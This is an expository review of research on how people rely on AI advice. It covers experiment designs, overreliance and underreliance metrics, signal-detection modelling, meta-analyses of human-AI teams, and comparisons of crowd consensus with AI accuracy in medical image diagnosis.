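# Human reliance on AI advice: expert consensus and language model predictions on vision and language tasks

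## How people are tested with and without advice

Research on human reliance on AI advice studies how people use a machine's advice when they make the final decision. A radiologist may read a mammogram next to software that suggests a diagnosis, or an investor may ask a chatbot which pension plan to pick. The advice is sometimes wrong, and the person rarely knows when. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and overreliance means following wrong advice. The same person can be prone to both, and advice improves decisions overall only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes.

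Much of the method comes from older research on how people advise one another. In a judge-adviser system, one participant (the judge) makes the decision, and an adviser gives an opinion that the judge can ignore. This set-up goes back to a 1995 paper by the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley. The adviser can be a friend, a panel of doctors or a computer program.

### From first answer to final answer

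In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran a simple version of this test with 202 people. Each participant looked at a photograph of a man, guessed his weight, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be within ten pounds of his actual weight. The participant then saw advice of 163 pounds (the man weighed 164), entered a second guess, which could be the same as the first, and rated that one too. Participants whose final guess was accurate were entered in a raffle with a $10 prize.

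The weight on advice measures how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163, and then answers 153 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. That is also a sensible benchmark when the adviser is one randomly chosen person, because the average of two such guesses is usually more accurate than either one. People tend to give advice less weight than that, and Logg and colleagues put the usual figure in earlier research at 30 to 35%.

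When the task is a choice between two options, participants can't move partway toward the advice, but the trial otherwise runs the same way. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants in Japan read a short profile of an American from old census data, with age, education, occupation, weekly hours and a few other facts. They predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with a short explanation, and had to pick out the features named in the explanation, which showed whether they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and gave a new confidence rating. Each participant went through 50 cases.

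Other experiments skip the first answer and show the advice with the case from the start, so the person answers only once. This is closer to how much working software operates, but it doesn't record what the person would have said alone. Researchers therefore need a comparison, such as unaided answers from a second group or from the same people on other cases. Whether answering first changes how people treat the advice is a separate experimental question. In both designs, people make their final decision after seeing the machine's output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) objects to this order because it leaves people to sort accurate advice from inaccurate advice using judgement that the advice may already have influenced.

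### What the adviser shows

The same answer can arrive bare or with a good deal attached to it. Five forms of support recur in the experiments.

| Form of support | What the person sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only support | The answer and nothing else | "163 pounds", in the experiment by Logg and colleagues |
| Explanation | The answer with reasons for it | An income prediction with the decisive facts of the profile put into plain language, in the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba |
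| Probability | The answer with a figure for how likely it is | "Melanoma, 72%" beside a photograph of a mole (an invented case) |
| Human consensus | The pooled answer, or the spread of answers, of several people | The average forecast of 275 earlier participants for a song's place in the charts, also from Logg and colleagues |
| Several AI advisers | Separate answers from more than one AI, which may disagree | Three or five income predictions shown one after another, from Tsuchiya and Baba |

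The 275 people who forecast the song charts had no special training, so their combined forecast is a crowd consensus. An expert consensus pools the judgments of trained people, such as a group of dermatologists who have looked at the same mole.

Studies in this literature use "AI" to mean very different things. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no rules that a computer had learned from 500 past cases. The researchers kept only trees that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right. That is 70%, barely better than the roughly 64% that participants initially scored on their own. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, only worded the explanations. The "algorithm" behind the 163-pound estimate was even simpler, an average of 415 earlier guesses. Findings about how readily people follow such advisers may well apply to strong modern AI, but findings about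 how much accuracy people gain will not, because that gain depends on how often the adviser is right.

### Pictures, words and the answer key

In visual tasks, participants answer from a picture. For example, they choose the shape missing from a patterned grid, judge whether a photographed skin lesion is cancerous, or count the people in a crowded photograph. Verbal tasks use text instead, such as a logic question, a claim to fact-check, or a patient case with symptoms and test results.

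Participants in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) were given personal finance scenarios with four or five options each. For each scenario, they chose an option, saw an AI financial adviser's response, and then kept or changed their choice. One group also read in its instructions that an AI that advises on every case had been shown to "produce better downstream decisions". A sentence like that can make people more inclined to accept the advice before they have seen any of it. Small differences in wording are one reason reliance figures from different laboratories are hard to compare.

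All these tasks need a right answer that the researchers know and the participants do not. Without one, the researchers cannot tell whether a participant who switched towards the advice was following good or bad advice. A puzzle is designed with a known answer. For a skin lesion, the answer can come from a laboratory test of the tissue, and for the income profiles it comes from the census. Such records have flaws. For example, Tsuchiya and Baba also used a task in which participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in court data an offence that the police never noticed looks the same as no offence.

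An answer key also lets researchers give wrong advice on cases they choose, so that every participant sees the same errors. But this means they also set the error rate, which may be far from that of any real product.

Many real decisions have no known correct answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, therefore measures only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. This shows how strongly the score influences the reader, but not whether it improves the reader's decisions.

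### Too much trust and too little

Complaints that people trust machines too little predate the experiments. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which statistical formulas forecast things like academic performance and parole violations better than people did, and the experts concerned did not believe it. Later, as cockpits gained more automated aids, aviation researchers worried that people trusted machines too much. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots for a habit of relying on automated cues instead of looking and checking for themselves. They called this habit automation bias and divided the resulting errors into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where people follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

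In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a flight simulation that ran on a 1990s personal computer. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never did.

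Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. But they missed 2.44 of the six events for which the aid gave no prompt, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was in front of them. By Skitka's averages, students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. In a follow-up experiment, a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about the bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but did not reduce omissions.

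*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge a fixed set of images. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

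The researchers made up the suggestions, with no AI involved. They also compared right advice with wrong advice, so the result doesn't show how these radiologists would have done with no advice. Still, the drop is very large for people doing their own job. Omission errors also occur in mammography. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. The readers also spent less time looking at those images.

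Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found people doing the reverse in *Algorithm Aversion*, a study of forecasting. Participants played an admissions officer predicting how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

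The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and nearly twice as large in a second task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw the model's forecasts alongside a human's, which were their own in four studies and another participant's in the fifth. The model did better in front of 83% of them, but as a group they still avoided it. Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion. Seeing the model's forecasts reliably lowered confidence in it, while seeing a person make larger errors mostly left confidence in that person unchanged.

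Logg and colleagues point out that participants in that work who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. The work therefore does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, though later papers often cite it as proof that they do. In their own experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. In the weight-guessing task, the average weight on advice was 0.45 among people who read that the estimate of 163 pounds came from an algorithm, and 0.30 among those who read that it came from other people. People also relied more on advice labeled as coming from an algorithm when they forecast songs' performance (0.37 against 0.21) and guessed about romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When 119 researchers in the field tried to predict the attraction result, on average they got its direction wrong.

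Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation, but the term slightly overstates the effect. The advice was only one pound off, yet even people who believed it came from an algorithm moved their estimates less than halfway towards it. Participants relied too little on both sources, though more on the algorithm. The preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Professional forecasters discounted the algorithm more than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

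These findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the people tested were in different situations. The student pilots were busy and had an aid that was nearly always right, so checking it was seldom worthwhile. The admissions forecasters had just seen a model make mistakes, and could use it only by handing over ten decisions at once. The weight guessers had no feedback and only had to adjust a number. But seeing errors does not always put people off. In Dijkstra's late-1990s work on logic problems, participants agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a human, even after they saw the system err. People also have no clear default preference. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 paper, found that people split about evenly when offered a plain choice between a human and an algorithm in various settings.

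### What large language models changed

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text, and often on images too, that answers in ordinary language. Older AI advisers showed every user the same number, category or warning. With an LLM, the user writes the question, and its wording can change the answer. The user can also argue or ask again. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with LLM support and found 17 patterns in how people and models divide the work. A trial with one fixed piece of advice covers only some of these patterns.

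LLMs also made explanations easy to produce. A gauge or a risk score comes without one, and previously a person had to write an explanation or a designer had to build one. An LLM will write a fluent argument for almost any answer. In the income experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave GPT-4o each tree's prediction and the three facts that had weighed most in it, and had it explain how those facts led to the prediction. Every tree was wrong on 15 of the 50 cases, and the explanations for those predictions were written in the same assured style as those for the other 35.

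Tsuchiya and Baba warn that this confident, persuasive manner may lead to overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the worry plausible for medicine but reports that none of the studies it found had tested it directly. A direct test would have to show people the same wrong answer with and without fluent reasons for it.

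## Measuring good and bad reliance

Researchers count different things to judge whether an aid makes people rely too heavily on an AI. In a trial where a person answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. For questions with a right answer, nearly every measure of reliance is a ratio between counts of some of these outcomes.

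*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the counts for seven clinical studies, two of which appear below. In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. In the colonoscopy study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips with advice from a real AI tool.

| | First answer | Advice | Final answer | Knee MRI | Colonoscopy |
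|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| B | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| C | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| D | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| E | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| F | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| G | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| H | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

Agreement with correct advice is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person gives the advised answer. Error recovery is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person still gives the right answer. The other measures are calculated from the same letters.

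| Measure | Formula | Knee MRI | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | (D + H) / (C + D + G + H) | 80% | 95% |
| Underreliance | (C + G) / (C + D + G + H) | 20% | 5% |
| Error recovery | (B + F) / (A + B + E + F) | 66% | 42% |
| Overreliance | (A + E) / (A + B + E + F) | 34% | 58% |
| Relative AI reliance | D / (C + D) | 16% | 77% |
| Relative self-reliance | F / (E + F) | 91% | 64% |

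The overreliance formula is exact only when there are two possible answers. With four or five options, a person can reject wrong advice and still pick another wrong answer, which is neither overreliance nor recovery.

### Why agreement can mislead

The radiologists agreed with the AI in 993 cases, a rate of 80%, but in 947 of those they had already given the right answer before they saw any advice. Only the cases where they initially disagreed with the AI show how they responded to its advice. In 284 cases the radiologists were initially wrong and the AI was right, and they switched to the right answer in 46 of them.

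In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that count only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

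*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats RAIR and RSR as two dimensions, each with an ideal score of 1. Describing a person's reliance requires both, because someone who ignores all advice has a perfect RSR and someone who follows all advice has a perfect RAIR. The radiologists, with a RAIR of 16% and an RSR of 91%, came close to ignoring the AI. The endoscopists followed it much more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

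Both measures need a first answer, so they don't work directly in experiments that show the advice from the start. They also assume that the advice caused the change. In the colonoscopy study, which *Beyond AI advice* also uses, the endoscopists gave their second diagnosis at least two weeks after their first. Some of them probably changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI, since rows B and G contain 418 cases in which the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong or both right at first and the endoscopist then switched diagnosis.

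For numerical estimates, the formula for the weight on advice is:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. It also doesn't measure whether the reliance was good, since a weight of 0.9 is desirable only when the advice is good.

### One set of answers, several rates

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people's reliance on AI was appropriate. The experiments sorted the eight outcomes in three competing ways. Ten used only the advice and the final answer. Another ten used Schemmer's approach, which also requires the first answer. The remaining two followed Cabitza and colleagues, who assess whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

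The three approaches use conflicting labels. When a person abandons a wrong answer for correct advice, the labels are "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance", respectively. When the person's initial answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, the case counts as overreliance under the approach based on the advice and final answer, but Schemmer's approach excludes it.

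The denominators differ too, so overreliance figures from two papers may not be comparable unless both use the same formula. For the radiologists, overreliance is 34% as a share of all wrong advice, 9% as a share of the wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer, and 4% under the formula in the review's appendix, which divides by all initial disagreements. Underreliance by the same three methods is 20%, 84% and nearly half.

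Some papers also copy the formulas incorrectly. The review swaps the numerator and denominator in the weight on advice, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* labels both of Schemmer's ratios RAIR.

Plain accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so these studies were better suited to detecting too much trust in AI than too little. Most also asked people to rate things such as trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis say these ratings do not measure whether people followed the right advice. The reviewers add that existing measures assume a fixed right answer and a choice to accept or reject. These measures therefore fit a classifier better than a chatbot whose reply may be partly right.

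### When a person can beat the AI

Agreement and recovery have one great advantage over the alternatives, which is that they add up to accuracy. Let q be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which its advice is right. In those cases the person is right only by giving the advised answer. In the remaining share, 1 − q, the person is right only by recovering from the error. So:

accuracy = q × agreement + (1 − q) × recovery

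For the radiologists, this is 0.802 × 0.80 + 0.198 × 0.66, or about 0.77. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any person, any AI and any set of cases, as long as each case has one right answer.

Someone who accepts every piece of advice has an agreement of 1 and a recovery of 0, and so scores exactly q. To beat the AI alone, a person's accuracy has to exceed q. Subtracting q × agreement from both sides gives the condition:

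(1 − q) × recovery > q × (1 − agreement)

The AI errors that the person corrects are on the left, and the correct advice that the person rejects is on the right. The radiologists corrected 203 errors and rejected 249 correct answers, so they had 46 fewer correct answers than the AI. The endoscopists corrected 1,199 errors and rejected 424 correct answers.

A hypothetical person with an agreement of 90% and a recovery of 50% judges 100 cases with advice from an AI that is 60% accurate. The person fixes 20 of the AI's 40 errors but rejects 6 of its 60 right answers, for a final accuracy of 74%.

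If the AI's accuracy is 95%, the same habits lower the final accuracy to 88%. Out of 100 answers, the person on average fixes 2.5 of the AI's five errors but rejects 9.5 of its 95 right answers. With a recovery of 50%, this person would have to accept more than 97.4% of the right advice to beat the AI. Even someone who fixed every error would need an agreement above 94.7%, and no one could gain more than five percentage points.

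Real people would probably behave differently with the two systems. They might reject less advice from an AI they knew was right 95% of the time. But they might also miss more of its errors, because they check less and because the remaining errors may be hard for anyone to spot. And 88%, though worse than the AI alone, could still be far better than the person would do alone.

Campagner and colleagues prove an equivalent condition using the person's first answer. If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, the condition simplifies, and a person working with a more accurate AI beats it only if they overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. The radiologists overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

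In three of the seven clinical studies, clinicians with AI advice did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. This is called complementarity, or synergy in many papers. In all three, the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI without advice. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the clinicians improved with advice but did not match the AI.

Judging by the counts that Campagner and colleagues report, clinicians in the four studies fell short of the AI mostly because they rejected good advice. They accepted correct advice in only 16% to 41% of the cases where they needed it. When the AI contradicted their correct answers, they kept between 85% and 91% of them. That is evidence against Campagner and colleagues' own explanation of those four failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it.

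### Telling good advice from bad

A person who rejects correct advice may be rejecting nearly all advice, or may be unable to tell correct advice from incorrect. These problems need different remedies. *Beyond AI advice* separates them with a model from signal detection theory, which describes how well someone distinguishes a signal (here, correct advice) from noise (incorrect advice).

The model covers tasks with two options. The person forms an answer with accuracy pH, and the AI independently forms one with accuracy pAI. If the two agree, the person keeps the answer. If they disagree, the person accepts the advice at a certain rate when it is right (the hit rate, HR) and at another rate when it is wrong (the false alarm rate, FAR). There are three ways to end up right:

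accuracy = pH × pAI + pH × (1 − pAI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − pH) × pAI × HR

The terms represent cases where the person and the AI are both right from the start, cases where the person rightly rejects the AI's advice, and cases where the person rightly switches to it. With two options, HR equals RAIR, and 1 − FAR equals RSR.

The researchers estimated the rates from ten pooled datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos, judging news headlines and predicting rearrest. The AIs were right 77% of the time overall. They were mostly small classifiers and statistical models, and the one chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5, so this is evidence about how people use advice from systems far weaker than those of 2026.

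People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time, so the false alarm rate was 20%.

Suppose that a person with an accuracy of 0.7 gets advice from an AI with an accuracy of 0.8, and responds at these pooled rates. Both are initially right in 56% of cases. The person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice in another 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 11.2%, and switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.34, or about 8.2%. The person's final accuracy is therefore about 75%, five points better than the person alone and five points worse than the AI alone. Their final answer would agree with correct advice 80% of the time, which looks respectable, but they would accept correct advice only about a third of the time when their first answer was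 wrong.

The model then uses the two rates to estimate two traits of the person. Discrimination, d', is how well they tell right advice from wrong advice. Response bias, c, is their tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality.

d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The value of c is positive when the person tends to reject advice and negative when they tend to accept it. The pooled rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were reluctant to take advice and poor at telling right advice from wrong.

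More trust can bring people up to the level of an AI that is more accurate than they are, but to get much beyond it they need to be better at telling right advice from wrong. If the person in the example keeps a d' of 0.43 and trusts the AI to the degree that makes them most accurate, they will accept about 93% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy will rise to just over 80%, which is no real improvement on letting the AI decide. With a d' of 1.5 and a neutral bias, they would reach about 85%.

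In the hotel review dataset, people told genuine reviews from fake ones with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%, so simply taking more advice would have helped a great deal. In the book review dataset, people judged whether reviews were positive with 88% accuracy and the AI with 84%. Their bias for or against taking advice was already close to neutral there, so only better discrimination between good and bad advice could have helped much.

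The 34% and 80% are rough estimates. In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers could not observe whether anyone changed their mind. Instead, they estimated the acceptance rate for each case as the fraction by which disagreement with the AI was lower in the group with advice than in the unaided group. They set the rate to zero when no unaided person had disagreed, which lowers the average, and when people had moved away from the advice, which raises it. The model's assumption that people and AI err independently is also a simplification, since both may misjudge a blurred photograph.

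The researchers tested the model's predictions by comparing AI advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, a method in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. The model correctly predicted which approach would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction without assuming normal distributions. It compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task, and splits their shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from failing to tell when to follow it.

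People may be reluctant to rely on AI partly because they overestimate themselves. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested 249 people on logic questions in *Knowing About Knowing* and found that participants who overestimated their own performance tended to reject good advice. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. But people who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse after the tutorial, possibly because they now thought they were better than the AI.

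### What the experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g so that different tasks could be compared. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

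On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Using only the better of the two would therefore have been more accurate on average.

The effect varied with the type of task. When people chose between set options, as in about 85% of the effect sizes, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19). That estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could easily be zero, but the difference between the effects for the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

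Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust advice about it. They point to an experiment that used the same design and an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

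Part of that contrast arises because people who are often right on their own have more chances to correct the AI and fewer chances to reject its help. If both groups had responded to advice at the pooled rates of 34% and 80%, the signal detection formula would give accuracies of about 63% for the reviews and 81% for the birds. The first is below the AI's accuracy and the second above it, even though both groups would be equally good at judging advice. This doesn't fully explain the bird group's 90%, so better judgement probably contributed too.

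The results behind the average of −0.23 also vary a lot. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone showed no overall effect. All these results reflect the set-ups that researchers chose to test. In over 95% of them, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance.

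A more pointed criticism is that participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. The typical study had 30 trials in one session, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. In those conditions, the human-AI combination slightly outperformed the better of the human or AI alone (g = 0.12), compared with g = −0.17 without feedback.

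Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them is weak. It is also correlational, because none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Still, people probably can't learn when to distrust an adviser if they never find out when it was wrong. In three datasets with results for each trial, Berger and colleagues also found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

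Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update covering only generative systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

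The comparison with the better party uses only the 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to −0.20. The authors checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. An AI from another company rechecked samples of the same size and agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models in it are probably well behind the best models of late 2026. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain this.

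## Human consensus compared with an AI prediction as advice

A doctor who is unsure about a mole can ask colleagues or run a photograph of it through an AI. One adviser can help more than the other because it is right more often, or because people respond to it differently. It also matters which cases an adviser gets wrong, because an adviser that makes the same mistakes as the doctor will seldom contradict a wrong diagnosis, however accurate it is overall.

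Experiments rarely separate the effects of these differences. Some give people advice from two real advisers, which differ in all these respects at once. Others give everyone the same advice and change only its stated source, which isolates the effect of the label but doesn't measure the effects of actual differences between the advisers.

### Four aids for diagnosing skin lesions

The experiment closest to a direct comparison predates LLMs. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet34 image network to sort close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. The network was right on 80.3% of a public set of test images. The researchers then recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners.

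Participants worked online through batches of 28 images, four of each diagnosis. They diagnosed each image unaided, then saw one of four aids and diagnosed it again.

| Aid | What the participant saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities | The network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | From 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Human frequencies | How often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | A net gain |
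| Malignancy probability | One figure from the network for how likely the lesion was to be malignant | No improvement |
| Similar images | Photographs with known diagnoses that the network had matched to the lesion | No improvement |

In this experiment, the form of the advice mattered more than whether people or a machine had produced it. The AI probabilities and the human frequencies came from different sources, but both gave a percentage for each diagnosis, and both helped. The malignancy figure and the similar images came from the same network as the AI probabilities, and neither helped. The main article gives no figure for the gain from the human frequencies, so it is unclear whether they helped more than the AI probabilities.

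A malignancy probability does little to narrow down seven diagnoses, though it might help someone decide whether to take a biopsy. Participants still responded to it, and on average they switched between benign and malignant diagnoses at a probability below 25% rather than at 50%. They spent 16.5 seconds per image when shown similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds when shown the AI probabilities and 4.5 seconds when shown the human frequencies. They also enlarged fewer of those similar images as the test went on.

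When participants changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the network's top-ranked diagnosis. They were more likely to switch when the network gave that diagnosis a much higher probability than their own. The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, while experts changed 14.7%. Experts who had answered quickly, which the researchers took as a sign of confidence, gained nothing from the AI.

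Tschandl and colleagues also tested 155 participants with deliberately faulty AI. On some images where the network had given the right diagnosis the highest probability, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came out highest. Genuine probabilities raised accuracy by a median of 9.5%, and faulty ones lowered it by a median of 6.3%. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable. Nobody saw faulty human frequencies, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would follow a mistaken crowd as readily as a mistaken AI.

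In a smaller test, eleven physicians reconsidered lesions they had earlier examined in person, without knowing they had seen the patients before. With the AI probabilities, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 55.6% to 75.0%.

*A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024) tested a newer image model, PanDerm, in a similar way. Seeing its probabilities made the 41 clinicians significantly more accurate on four of the seven diagnoses. The published version describes the same website and pool of test images as the 2020 experiment, but the study did not compare the AI with a human consensus.

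### How often each adviser is right

For 600 of the skin images, Tschandl and colleagues had diagnoses from at least three people. They drew random groups of three to five diagnoses for each image and took the most common one as the group's answer. Single raters were right 64.8% of the time and groups 73.7%, close to the AI's 76.9%.

Much larger crowds answer a weekly web quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case has a picture, usually a short description, and five possible answers. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* (Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) compared nine AI models with the votes on 945 of these cases, which drew about 90,000 votes each. A smaller 2025 comparison used 100 of the quiz's eye cases and six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table lists both alongside the skin images.

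| Cases | Average person | Most common human answer | Best single AI | Most common AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 skin images, 2020 | 64.8% | 73.7% (groups of three to five) | 76.9% (ResNet34) | Not tested |
| 945 quiz cases, 2024 | 49.4% | 90.8% | 59.8% (Claude 3 Haiku) | No better than the best model |
| 100 eye cases from the quiz, 2025 | 50.4% | 93.0% | 72.0% (GPT-4o) | 65.3% |

People who are right half the time individually are right nine times out of ten as a group because their mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. If 40% of voters choose the right answer and the other 60% divide evenly among four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 15% and the right one wins. With 90,000 votes, chance has little effect on the result. The crowd failed on 87 of the 945 cases. Seven of these were ties, and in the other 80 a single wrong answer got more votes than the right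 one.

Voting helped the AI models much less. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues pooled the four best models and found no improvement over the best one alone. On the eye cases, the models' most common answer was less accurate than GPT-4o alone. A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes, and several weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

These comparisons are already out of date as a ranking of people and machines. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models available in June 2025 on 200 cases from the same quiz. OpenAI's o4-mini-high got 94% right, Claude 4 Opus 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.5%. A hospital physician with three years of training in internal medicine got 70.5%. The two sets of quiz cases overlap only from August 2021 to December 2023, so the 94% is not directly comparable with the crowd's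 earlier 90.8%. Still, a single model did about as well as a crowd of tens of thousands of voters, on a test where the best model a year or so earlier got 60%.

The quiz may overstate the models' ability, since its cases and answers are public and could be in their training data. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results. In the later test, o4-mini-high scored 92.5% without the pictures and 91.5% with only the pictures, which is surprising for cases that pair a picture with a description.

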